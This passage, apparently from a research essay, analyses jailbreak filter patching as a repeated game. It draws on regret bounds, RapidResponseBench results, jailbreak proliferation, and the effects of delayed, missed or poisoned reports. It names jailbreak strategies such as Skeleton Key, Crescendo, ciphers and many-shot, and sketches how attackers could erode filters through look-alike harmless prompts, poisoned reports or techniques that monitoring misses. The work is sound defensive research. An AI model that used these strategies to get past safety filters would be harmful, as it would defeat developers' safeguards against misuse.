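During the first half, the defender learns to use L. From about round 5,500, R has the best record, so the defender switches to it and the attacker gains 2 per round. Filter M would be the right reply to attack 2, but the defender avoids it until the end because it did badly in the first half. With Hedge, at the learning rate suited to this range of payoffs, the attacker gains about 7,850 over the whole game. The defender's regret stays small because no single filter would have earned it more than 0 in total.

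In a zero-sum game, where the attacker gains only what the defender loses, the attacker can't exceed the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round, because the upper bound on a no-regret defender's average loss approaches the value of the game. Deng and colleagues prove that the same holds when the defender has only two actions.

A false refusal hurts the defender and usually gives the attacker nothing, so patching is not a zero-sum game. An attacker might exploit this by sending many harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The strict filters would block them and incur losses, so the learning algorithm would lower those filters' weights. The attacker could then send the jailbreaks that only those filters would have stopped.

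But such a plan would require the attacker to control a large share of the traffic, and most jailbreakers probably lack the numbers and coordination for that. He would also need to know the defender's payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in some games, an attacker who doesn't know these payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to find even his best fixed mixture against a mean-based defender.

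A defender can protect itself by using an algorithm with low swap regret. Swap regret is the total the defender could have gained by replacing each filter, in all the rounds where it used that filter, with the best alternative for those rounds. In the example, the defender used R in about 4,500 rounds, nearly all of them against attack 2, and M would have earned it 1 more in each. Its swap regret is therefore about 4,500, although its ordinary regret is small. A defender with low swap regret would have moved to M and left the attacker with a loss of 2 per round. Deng and colleagues prove that an attacker can gain at most the Stackelberg value per round, plus a vanishing amount, against a defender whose swap regret grows more slowly than T. Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with this property.

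Low swap regret limits what the attacker can gain, but it doesn't always give the defender its own best result. Brown and colleagues consider two players who both use low-swap-regret algorithms. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of non-random choices that neither player would gain by changing alone), at least one player would do substantially better by committing to a suitable fixed mixture of choices. However, a defender would need to know the attackers' payoffs to calculate that mixture.

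## How much protection does a patch built from a few observed jailbreaks give?

In the main published test, a patch built from one example of each jailbreak technique stopped nearly all later prompts using the same techniques and most prompts using altered versions. Regret bounds don't guarantee results this good. But the test covered only one update, and attackers could not adapt to the patched filter. The evidence on entirely new techniques is mixed, and filters seem to miss more of the jailbreaks that least resemble their training data.

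### RapidResponseBench

Peng and colleagues published RapidResponseBench with their rapid-response proposal in November 2024. It simulates a developer who notices a few successful jailbreaks of a released model and builds a patch from them. It uses six attack strategies, each with a variant that the developer doesn't see before patching.

| Strategy | What the developer may see | Held-out variant |
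|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A prompt that an attacking model has refined until it works | Some words translated or misspelt, random characters added |
| ReNeLLM | A request hidden in an unfinished table or computer program | A request hidden in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | An instruction to put a warning before harmful answers instead of refusing | A further instruction to begin with a phrase of agreement |
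| Many-shot jailbreaking | A long prompt full of examples of a model giving harmful answers | More examples |
| Crescendo | A conversation that approaches the forbidden subject gradually | The user's messages in an encoding |
| Cipher | A request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | A request in Morse code |

Peng and colleagues ran every strategy on 100 harmful requests to produce the examples, and on two other sets of 100 to produce the test prompts. No request appears in more than one set, so a filter can't score well by memorising requests. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with Llama Guard 2 checking the prompts. Peng and colleagues measured false refusals on a version of WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT, that excludes inappropriate content.

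### From one example to a thousand

A single example is very little to train a classifier on, so all the patching methods in the study begin by multiplying it. Peng and colleagues call this step jailbreak proliferation:

1. Give a language model the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request.
2. Ask it to summarise the strategy, and then to write a new jailbreak that applies the strategy to the new request.
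3. Do this 1,000 times for each strategy, with many different requests.

A model expands six observed jailbreaks into about 6,000, but not all the copies are faithful. In one case it was supposed to write a Skeleton Key prompt asking how to make a bomb, but wrote one asking how to build a device that warns a neighbourhood of an emergency. If such a prompt is labelled as a jailbreak in the training data, the filter could learn to refuse harmless questions.

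Peng and colleagues compared five ways of turning this material into a patch:

- Guard Fine-tuning trains the classifier further on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Regex uses a language model to write text patterns that match the known jailbreaks, and blocks any prompt that fits one of the patterns.
- Embedding converts prompts into lists of numbers and fits a simple statistical classifier to them.
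- Guard Few-shot leaves the classifier as it is, but shows it the five known jailbreaks most similar to the incoming prompt.
- Defense Prompt adds a short text to the user's prompt, reminding the model to consider the request carefully.

### Results after one example

Guard Fine-tuning did best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the held-out variants, relative to the rate before the patch. If a strategy and its variant each succeeded 40% of the time before the patch, the original would succeed 0.16% of the time afterward and the variant 2.6%. The average of the two, 1.4%, is close to the 1.3% that Peng and colleagues measured over both kinds of test prompt, so 40% is probably a fair guess. An attacker who modestly changes a patched jailbreak would then succeed about 16 times as often as one who reuses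 it unchanged.

The 99.6% figure is based on very few successful prompts. Six strategies, 100 requests and three models make at most 1,800 attempts, so a 0.16% success rate means about three successes. Four more would have lowered the figure to 99%.

Proliferation accounts for much of the protection. Without it, Guard Fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. For the comparison without proliferation, Peng and colleagues repeated the observed jailbreak until the training set was the same size, so the gain came from the variety of the generated examples rather than extra training. Using a more capable generating model helped less. The success rate fell by about 40%, though not steadily, between the weakest model, with 8 billion parameters, and the strongest, with 405 billion.

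Regex also worked well on the strategies it had seen, with a more than 15-fold cut after one example, but both it and Embedding lost much more of their effect on the variants. This is unsurprising for Regex, since a pattern that matches one prompt's wording can easily miss the same trick in other words. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) similarly criticises defences that accumulate rules, and adds that defences that store past attacks generalise weakly to variants, although it makes these points to support its own rival system. Guard Few-shot held up better on the variants. Defense Prompt sometimes did better on them than on the originals, but gained little from proliferation.

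All five methods increased false refusals on WildChat, and Guard Fine-tuning increased them least. Peng and colleagues set its blocking threshold to keep the share of refused prompts the same as before, so the filter didn't improve merely by blocking more prompts. They point out, however, that the patch was trained on WildChat and Llama Guard 2 probably wasn't. Part of the good result may come from the classifier learning what WildChat prompts look like, and the patch might cause more false refusals on other traffic.

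A later experiment is somewhat reassuring on this point. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the pipeline with Llama Guard 4 as the filter and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 as the generating models, and tested three of the six strategies. With training data that had not been poisoned, the patched filter blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of harmless prompts in four collections, only one of which supplied its training data. Those rates would give 8 to 31 false refusals among the 980 harmless prompts in the earlier example of 1,000. At c = 0.05, these refusals add at most 1.6 to the loss, compared with 20 for letting every jailbreak through.

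Huang and colleagues mainly studied false reports fed into the patching process. Their set-up doesn't test the one-example result, because they used 300 observed jailbreaks per strategy and trained the filter until it recognised at least 90% of held-back prompts from each. Nobody seems to have repeated the one-example test on current models, even though Huang and colleagues say Anthropic uses the rapid-response approach in safeguards it introduced in 2025.

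### One update is not a whole game

RapidResponseBench scores a filter once, after a single update. In the repeated game, this score corresponds to the loss from jailbreaks in the rounds immediately after a patch. The defender's total loss would also include losses from jailbreaks that succeeded before the patch, from false refusals, and from whatever attackers do once they notice the change. The benchmark also has no comparator class, so its results can't be converted into regret.

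The attackers in the benchmark are also oblivious: the test prompts are fixed sets, so even PAIR can't respond to the patched filter. Attacks tuned to the defense, like those of Nasr and colleagues, could make the 93.6% reduction in attack success on variants much smaller. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the patching method may be able to work around it. For example, an attacker could look for techniques that language models imitate badly, so that the filter trains on poor copies.

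The held-out variants are a weaker test of a patch than this kind of adaptation would be. Peng and colleagues chose them, and some overlap with strategies the developer has already seen. The PAIR variant uses translated words, misspellings and random characters, as does ReNeLLM, and the Crescendo variant encodes its messages, much as Cipher does. Since the developer receives examples of all six strategies together, some of the protection against a variant may come from an example of a different strategy. In practice, techniques usually turn up one at a time, so the first patch would lack examples of other strategies.

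### Why generalising from one example matters

How well a patch generalises determines how many jailbreaks succeed with each new technique. Suppose attackers discover one technique a month and make 1,000 attempts with each, 40% of which would succeed against an unpatched filter. Suppose also that the developer patches immediately after the first success.

| Effect of each patch | Successful jailbreaks in a year |
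|---|---|
| Blocks only the exact prompt observed, and attackers reword it | about 4,800 |
| Cuts success by 93.6%, as on the held-out variants | about 320 |
| Cuts success by 99.6%, as on the same strategies | about 31 |

In the first case, patching achieves almost nothing. If a patch instead stopped every use of a technique after one example, only 12 jailbreaks would succeed, one for each technique. Such a patch is in effect a blocklist of techniques, so it doesn't need a separate entry for every rewording.

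Regret bounds do not guarantee that a patch will generalise like this. Hedge's bound has to hold even if each new jailbreak has nothing in common with the earlier ones, and it covers only filters that already exist. Whether a filter built from one jailbreak will stop the next depends on the training method and on how attackers behave, both of which the theory takes as given.

The theory of learning from random samples assumes that future prompts resemble past ones, but its guarantee is weak after one example. Even for the simple threshold filter, the bound on the probability of an error is still one half.

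The large cuts in the benchmark therefore probably depend on what language models have already learned in training. A model trained on text about Caesar ciphers can produce hundreds of enciphered requests from one example, and a classifier built on a language model can learn to recognise them. Both models may fail on a technique unlike anything in their training data.

### How much new jailbreaks borrow from old ones

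A patch can help against a new technique to the extent that the technique reuses parts of old ones. People who write jailbreaks by hand often borrow from existing ones. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 of the 43 participants in the expert groups imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, and they often kept the same keywords, such as the names of imaginary AI models. Attackers also often combine known techniques. In the attack conversations analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most attempts were labelled with several techniques.

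Many attackers may also use the same few popular prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website for sharing jailbreaks, to simulate which prompts people would have used on each day of 2023. Some jailbreaks came to dominate the daily samples, and others later replaced them. The simulation assumes that people choose prompts roughly in proportion to the votes each prompt received, which seems plausible for beginners but less so for experts.

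On the other hand, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and found that the most common ones made up only a small fraction of all tactics. A developer who had patched all the popular tactics would still face many rare ones. People also have little reason to be original while old prompts still work. If developers patched quickly, copying would stop working, and the remaining successful attackers might be much more inventive than the participants in these studies.

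Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, built a defence on the assumption that jailbreaks share parts. They broke thirteen techniques down into 21 basic manipulations, such as replacing words or translating the text, and trained a model to look for these manipulations before answering. They then tested it on three attacks that the manipulations largely covered and on four that they classed as unseen. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on the JailbreakBench requests were:

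| Attacks | Success rate with no defence | Success rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Three seen attacks | 30% to 94% | 0% to 1% |
| Four unseen attacks | 88% to 94% | 2.5% to 6.3% |

The unseen attacks still succeeded several times as often as the seen ones, but most of the protection carried over to them. This supports the idea of shared parts, although Pu and colleagues themselves chose which attacks counted as unseen.

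A stricter test is to remove a whole type of jailbreak from the training data and count how many prompts of that type the classifier misses. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) did this for five types in turn, using a small language model as the classifier. It missed none of the instructions to act as a superior system or to enter an unrestricted mode. It missed 4% of role-play prompts, 4% of requests to simulate a jailbreak, and 8% of ethical appeals, which are moral arguments for breaking the model's rules. When trained on every type, it missed 1.7%.

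Hawkins and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the types. Three of the five belong to one family, and the ethical appeals resemble the rest least. The real gap may be larger than the measured one. A second classifier, which was a little over 80% accurate, assigned most of the prompts to their types, so some prompts of the type meant to be unseen probably stayed in the training data.

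Other filters do much worse on unfamiliar attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 harmful prompts in plain form. It blocked 50%, 20% and 12% when the prompts were disguised with each of three jailbreak methods absent from its training. The lowest figure was for Base64, a standard way of encoding text.

The results in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) suggest the opposite. This defence adjusts some of the protected model's attention heads, the components that relate words in a prompt to one another. After training on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% after training on three families of harmful prompts. If that result holds up, observed jailbreaks add very little to this kind of defence.

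The two tests used different attacks, so the contrast may mean less than it seems to, but it has a plausible explanation. A model that answers a request in Base64 must have worked out what the request means, and a defence inside the model can use that information. A separate filter has to decode the prompt itself, and a small filter may not be able to.

### False refusals close to the patch

A low false refusal rate on WildChat shows that a patch does little harm to ordinary traffic. It gives less information about harmless prompts that resemble the patched jailbreak, because they are rare in WildChat. A patch against role-play jailbreaks might make the model refuse a novelist's request for a role-play scene, even if the overall rate hardly changes.

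*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this problem. It starts with a prompt that has drawn a harmful answer from a particular model, then generates 29 similar prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful purpose but change the form, for instance by paraphrase, translation or different punctuation. Five keep the original's structure but ask for something harmless, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless question. A model with a good patch should refuse the original and its nineteen harmful variants, and answer the ten harmless prompts.

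Canesse and colleagues tested four patching methods that alter a model's internal state as it runs. Scores on a standard exam-style test of general ability could stay nearly unchanged while the patched models refused many of the similar harmless prompts. These methods aren't filters, and a fine-tuned classifier may be more precise, but testing a filter only on WildChat would miss the same kind of error. Similarly, after training on plain harmful requests, *AttentionSwitch* blocked only 1.5% of ordinary harmless prompts, but its over-refusal rate, which researchers usually measure on harmless prompts that look dangerous, was 10.3%.

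If attackers or circumstances change the mix of harmless traffic during the repeated game, a filter's loss from false refusals on last month's prompts can be a poor guide to its later loss. For example, more users may start asking harmless questions close to a patched subject.

### Judging which attacks succeeded

Peng and colleagues treat a language model's verdict as the truth about which answers are harmful. They took this judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels, and the JailbreakBench method was one of the two weakest. On 330 answers that weren't outright refusals, it agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 answers, 30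 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real successes. Mu ran the method on a different language model from the one in RapidResponseBench, so the error rates there may differ.

Answers wrongly flagged as successful jailbreaks inflate the measured success rate both before and after a patch, so much of this error may cancel out when the result is reported as a percentage reduction. Missed successes are more worrying because the same judge determines which jailbreaks the simulated developer observes and which test prompts count as successes. If the judge consistently misses some kind of harmful answer, the developer never patches the jailbreaks that produce it, and the benchmark never counts them against the patch.

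Human testers could provide a more realistic measurement, but they may find too few jailbreaks for developers to learn much about their patching. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests that when a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer should edit it into several versions, give each version to a different tester, and treat the results as separate trials of the patching process.

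A test would also make patching look worse than it is if it ignored how slowly real attackers may make queries. In that safety case, patching runs only once every 24 hours. A tester with a prepared set of harmful requests could submit them all before the next patch, while a real attacker might make only a few queries and then spend the rest of the day acting on the answers.

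## How do late, missing and false reports of jailbreaks weaken the guarantee?

Hedge's bound assumes that after every round the defender immediately and correctly learns how each filter would have handled the prompt, which no developer does. Late reports multiply the bound by roughly the square root of the delay, and false reports add to it in proportion to their number. A developer who reviews only a random share of prompts still has a guarantee, but that guarantee can fail completely if they consistently miss one kind of jailbreak.

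### How developers learn of jailbreaks

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes in some detail how the company looks for jailbreaks that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

- Monitoring classifiers examine conversations after they have taken place. They can be more accurate than the filters that run during a conversation because they don't have to be fast or cheap.
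- A bug bounty pays outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field.
- Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.
- Red teams, which are testers working with the developer, attack the system themselves.

Anthropic listed most of the same measures in its risk report of February 2026. It also accepts reports from users by email, and reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities. Investigations of actual misuse are another source. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and whose methods it studied to strengthen its safeguards.

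OpenAI uses similar channels. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000. In earlier work with the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI strengthened its prototype safeguards after each round of attacks by the institute's testers.

*Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system modelled on malware defence. One part turns newly discovered attacks into protections, another collects and monitors data, and a third releases updated detectors without interrupting service to customers.

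Few developers publish response times. Anthropic says it can often fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, while a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. Training a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, but deployment can add days. These times don't seem to include the period before anyone notices the jailbreak.

Anthropic also predicted in 2025 that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. If each one takes five days to fix, new ones can appear at most once every 25 to 50 days for the prediction to hold.

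### Late reports

Suppose that every report arrives, but d rounds late. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, describe a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich published in 2002:

1. Set up d + 1 separate copies of Hedge.
2. Let the copies take turns, so that each one handles every (d + 1)th round.
3. When the report on a round arrives, give it to the copy that handled that round.

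By the time a copy's next turn comes, it has the report on its previous one, so no copy ever experiences a delay. Each copy plays T/(d + 1) rounds, and the ordinary bound limits its regret over those rounds. The total regret is at most the sum over all copies:

$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\,T\ln N}{2}}$$

With N = 1,000 filters, T = 10,000 rounds and a delay of d = 99 rounds, each of the 100 copies of the algorithm handles 100 rounds. Each copy's loss can exceed the best filter's by up to 18.6, so the total regret bound rises from 186 to about 1,858.

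Weinberger and Ordentlich showed that no method has a better worst case than running a hundred copies, even though the copies learn nothing from one another. An attacker can send each prompt 100 times in a row. The first report on a prompt then arrives only after its last repetition, so the defender in effect plays a game of 100 rounds in which every loss counts 100 times.

*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020) points out two practical drawbacks: the defender must know the longest delay in advance and must run many copies of the algorithm in parallel. Joulani and colleagues remove the need to know the longest delay by letting any copy that isn't waiting for a report take the next round, and creating a new copy if all of them are waiting. This requires one more copy than the largest number of reports outstanding at any time. If delays vary at random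 around an average of 99 rounds, their result gives a bound of about 2,500 in the same example.

This method still does badly if many reports are late at once. Suppose a monitoring failure delays the reports on 100 consecutive rounds by 100 rounds each, and all other reports arrive immediately. The defender needs about 100 copies, so the bound is ten times as high as with no delay. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (2026) refines the method so that the bound grows with the square root of the sum of T and the total delay. Here the total delay is 10,000 rounds, equal to T, so the bound rises by a factor of about 1.4, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor.

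To apply these results to patching, a round must be a single decision with its own loss, and the developer must know which round each report refers to. If a round is one prompt, d is the number of prompts that arrive between a decision and the update based on it, which could be millions. The number of prompts cancels out, however. Regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2}\cdot\frac{d+1}{T}}$$

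which depends only on the number of filters and on how many times the delay fits into the whole game. The table gives the bound for 1,000 filters and a year of steady traffic.

| Time from a prompt to the update based on it | Delays that fit into a year | Extra losses per 100 prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 2,920 | 3.4 |
| 1 day | 365 | 9.7 |
| 10 days | 37 | 31 |
| 18 days | 20 | 41 |

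Three hours is roughly the time Anthropic needs to train and evaluate a classifier, and 18 days is the time it took to announce the new classifier for Fable 5. The bound for 18 days is nearly the same as the 42 per 100 for a year of 20 rounds, where each interval between patches counts as one round. So counting every prompt as a round doesn't improve the guarantee if the filter still changes only every few weeks.

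Late reports may be more useful in practice than in the worst case, because attackers don't replace all their methods every day. To test this, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half. After it trained a classifier on generated variants of the earlier prompts, the attack success rate on the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the testers who wrote the later prompts were not responding to the new classifier, so the result doesn't show how fast reports become outdated once attackers see a patch. The update also raised false refusals on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

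The theorem of Joulani and colleagues also requires that a report's delay not depend on the defender's decision, but with jailbreaks it probably does. If the defender refuses a harmless request, the user may complain within minutes, but if it answers a jailbreak, the mistake can go unnoticed for months. The developer could make all the delays equal by holding every report until a common deadline, but it would then learn only as fast as the slowest reports arrive, and it would still miss jailbreaks that nobody reports.

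### Blocked prompts

When a filter blocks a prompt, the model gives no answer for a monitor to judge. Unless the user complains or someone reviews the prompt, the developer never learns whether the refusal was correct. Theorists call this apple tasting, because a taster learns whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long analysed it in 2000. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the spam filter as an example, since people seldom check the emails it removes.

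The cautious rule for the most serious jailbreaks blocks a prompt whenever any remaining filter would. One-sided feedback undermines this rule. If the developer never learns that it refused a harmless prompt, it removes no filters and can repeat the mistake indefinitely.

The remedy of Helmbold and colleagues is to answer a small random share q of the prompts that the filter would normally block. Take a method that, with full information, lets through at most m jailbreaks and makes at most r false refusals, and that changes only after errors it knows about. Its expected number of errors now has three parts:

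- It still lets through at most m jailbreaks that it takes for harmless prompts.
- It deliberately answers at most qT jailbreaks.
- It discovers only a share q of its false refusals, so it makes up to about r/q of them before it has learned from r.

The sum of the last two is smallest when $q = \sqrt{r/T}$, which gives a total of

$$m + 2\sqrt{rT}$$

For the halving algorithm with 1,000 filters and 10,000 prompts, m and r are each at most 9. The defender should then answer 3% of the prompts it would normally block, which gives a bound of 609 errors, compared with 9 under full information.

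The actual loss may be much lower, because the bound allows for a jailbreak in every round. If only 200 of the 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks, answering 3% of the blocked prompts lets through about six jailbreaks on average. The 300 or so false refusals add as much loss as 15 missed jailbreaks at c = 0.05. With the halving algorithm's own 9 errors, the total loss is about 30.

Even six deliberately answered jailbreaks would be unacceptable if they concerned weapons of mass destruction. A developer could instead have the model answer a sample of blocked prompts and send the answers only to a reviewer. This takes computing power and the reviewer's time, but it provides the missing information without releasing anything harmful.

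Raman and colleagues show that one-sided feedback can also make one class of filters much harder to learn than another, even when both have Littlestone dimension 1. If every filter blocks exactly one prompt, the defender still makes only one error. If every filter answers exactly one prompt and blocks the rest, the defender has to search for that prompt among its own refusals, and with infinitely many possible prompts its errors grow with the square root of T.

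Raman and colleagues prove that when no filter is perfect, regret is at most $3\sqrt{dT\ln T}$, where d is now the Littlestone dimension. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 2,900, while the comparable bound with full information is 679. The guarantee is weaker, but regret per round still tends to zero as T grows.

### Reviewing a random share of prompts

A developer with millions of users can't label every prompt, whether the filter blocked it or not. Suppose a reviewer labels each prompt with probability p, decided by chance alone, and the defender updates Hedge only after those prompts. There are about pT of them, so regret on the reviewed prompts is at most $\sqrt{pT\ln N/2}$. Because chance alone selected them, expected regret on all prompts is 1/p times as large:

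$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{pT\ln N}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2p}}$$

The bound is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$. In the example with 1,000 filters and 10,000 rounds, it is 186 if the reviewer labels every prompt, 588 if he labels a tenth of them, and 1,858 if he labels one in 100. A delay of 99 rounds also gives a bound of 1,858, because in both cases the defender has only about 100 separate chances to learn.

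If 200 of 10,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a random 1% sample will contain about two of them, so random review is a poor way to find rare attacks. The developer can do better by reviewing, for example, half of the prompts that look suspicious and 1% of the others. To keep its estimates unbiased, it counts each reviewed prompt twice if it looked suspicious and 100 times otherwise. This weighting works as long as every prompt has a known chance of review and the reviewer labels it correctly.

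### Attacks that nobody notices

The correction fails if some jailbreaks are hard to recognise and the developer doesn't know how often it misses them. Suppose attackers make 1,000 role-play attempts and 4,000 encoded ones, and the developer can run either a role-play filter or an encoding filter. Suppose its monitoring detects 90% of role-play jailbreaks but only 1% of encoded ones, perhaps because the model's answers to encoded prompts are also encoded.

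| Filter | Jailbreaks it would let through | Of these, recognised by monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play filter | 4,000 | 40 |
| Encoding filter | 1,000 | 900 |

Hedge would put nearly all its weight on the role-play filter, which appears to let through 40 jailbreaks but actually lets through 4,000. Hedge's true regret is about 3,000, and would be about 30,000 with ten times as many attempts. If the developer knew the two detection rates, it could recover the true totals by dividing each count by its rate.

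If monitoring never detects a certain kind of jailbreak, no learning method can help. Suppose prompts of a certain style are either all harmless or all jailbreaks, and the developer receives the same reports in both cases. If the developer blocks these prompts with probability b, it loses 1 − b per prompt if they are jailbreaks and cb if they are harmless. In each case some fixed filter would have lost nothing. Whatever b is, one of the two losses is at least c/(1 + c), or about 4.8% for c = 0.05, so regret in that case is at least 476 over 10,000 such prompts and grows in proportion to their number.

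*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a classification of games with incomplete feedback as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. The best possible regret stays constant in trivial games and grows as $\sqrt{T}$ in easy ones, $T^{2/3}$ in hard ones and $T$ in hopeless ones. Apple tasting is easy because the defender can always get the information by answering. A game with undetectable jailbreaks is hopeless because neither answering nor blocking provides any information.

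Developers can estimate some of their detection rates. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on its bug bounty systems, where it knows people are trying to get past the filters, to see how many of them the monitoring catches. This measures how well monitoring detects the techniques bounty hunters use, but someone who wants to keep a jailbreak working has a reason to choose a different technique that monitoring is less likely to catch.

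A developer's rules for accepting reports also affect what it learns. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general safety bounty if they only make the model use rude language or give information easily found with a search engine. That is a sensible use of money, but OpenAI can learn little about how often such jailbreaks occur by counting the reports it accepts.

Anthropic thinks a threat actor is unlikely to find a highly effective jailbreak long before bounty hunters and people who publish jailbreaks do. That judgement concerns unreported jailbreaks, on which the company by definition has no data. Safeguards can also be missing for a long time before anyone notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in coverage by the company's biological-weapons classifiers, from May 2025 to April 2026. A lack of alerts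 from the contractor chats would not have meant that they were safe.

### A method with a regret bound on language models

One method with a proved regret bound has been run on language models with incomplete feedback, but it addresses wrong answers, not jailbreaks. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a system that answers a question only if a confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise says "I don't know". The user gives a thumbs up or down. An adversary may choose the questions based on everything the system has done so far.

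The system learns which threshold to use, choosing from a fixed list H. A learner that observes only the result of its own choice ordinarily has regret of order $\sqrt{T|H|\ln|H|}$. Lee and colleagues reduce this to $\sqrt{T\ln|H|}$, the same order as with full information, by applying each verdict to every threshold that would have led to the same decision. If the system answers with a confidence score of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have given the same answer, so the user's verdict applies to all of them. If the system withholds that answer, every threshold above 0.7 would have withheld it too. With 1,000 thresholds, reusing verdicts this way shrinks the regret bound by a factor of about 32, ignoring constants.

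They also convert the regret bound into a limit on the share of the system's answers that are wrong. That share can exceed a preset target, but the permitted excess shrinks over more rounds. In tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 on general-knowledge questions and simulated conversations, some of them adversarial, the method kept the share of errors under control and still answered a reasonable number of questions.

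A jailbreak filter that blocks prompts above a certain score has the same structure, so the mathematics could probably apply to it too. The main obstacle is feedback. People who get a wrong answer to a factual question have some reason to mark it as wrong, but someone who has obtained instructions for a weapon won't report it. The developer would need to detect jailbreaks through its own monitoring, and the regret bound would then hold only for the ones it detects.

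### False reports

A false report may come from a mistaken judge, a confused user or someone who wants to damage the filter. Even one can break the halving algorithm's guarantee, because it can make the defender permanently remove the perfect filter from its list.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a similar weakness in standard algorithms for choosing among options with stable average rewards. These algorithms base most of their decisions on a short initial trial period. False data in about log T of the first rounds can make them discard the best option, and they never recover because they never try it again. An attacker who can send only a few false reports would therefore send them early.

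Hedge is more robust because it never removes a filter completely. Let C be the total corruption, which is the largest change that false data makes to any filter's loss in each round, added over all rounds. If every false report concerns a different prompt, C is at most the number of false reports. Hedge's usual bound holds for the reported losses. The defender's true total can be at most C higher than its reported total, and the best filter's true total can be at most C lower than its reported one, so the true regret is at most

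$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} + 2C$$

With 1,000 filters, 10,000 rounds and 100 false reports, this is 386, regardless of when the reports arrive.

For options with stable averages, Lykouris and colleagues designed an algorithm whose regret grows only with powers of log T plus a term proportional to C. It runs several learners in parallel and uses the slower ones rarely, so they receive only a small share of the false data and are less affected by it. When a slower learner rules out an option, the faster ones must rule it out too. The algorithm works without being given C in advance. The researchers also prove that any algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically when all the data is true can't avoid regret proportional to C when some of it is false.

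*Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) is closer to Hedge's setting, since the defender sees a reported loss for every filter and only the reports are false. If the best filter's average loss is lower than the next best's by Δ, regret is of order $\ln N/\Delta + C$. For 1,000 filters and Δ = 0.02, the first term is about 345 for any number of rounds, compared with Hedge's worst-case bound of 1,858 over a million rounds. The result assumes that losses are drawn from a fixed distribution, which may hold for harmless traffic but probably not for jailbreaks.

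*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) covers an opponent who chooses both the true losses and the false reports, within a known limit C. The corruption term in the regret is again proportional to C. The paper also explains why false reports do more harm when feedback is incomplete. An algorithm must give more weight to each result from an option it rarely tries, so if it tries an option 1% of the time, one false result can count as much as 100. Similarly, if a developer reviews 1% of its prompts and ten of the resulting labels are false, the corruption term rises from 20 to 2,000.

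In the worst case, false reports that occur at a constant rate keep the true regret per round from tending to zero. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and both kinds of filter error count equally. If the wrong labels occur by chance, they narrow the apparent difference between any two filters by a fifth but don't change their ranking, and Hedge's bound rises only from 186 to 232. If an opponent chooses which labels are wrong, the bound rises to 2,186. An automatic judge's errors probably fall between these cases, because such a judge tends to mislabel some kinds of answer more often than others.

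Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that poisoned submissions can corrupt filters that developers update by rapid response. The bounds above apply only to a defender who shifts weight among existing filters. Nothing in the theory limits how much a few false examples can change a filter that the developer trains on them.

### The cost of checking reports

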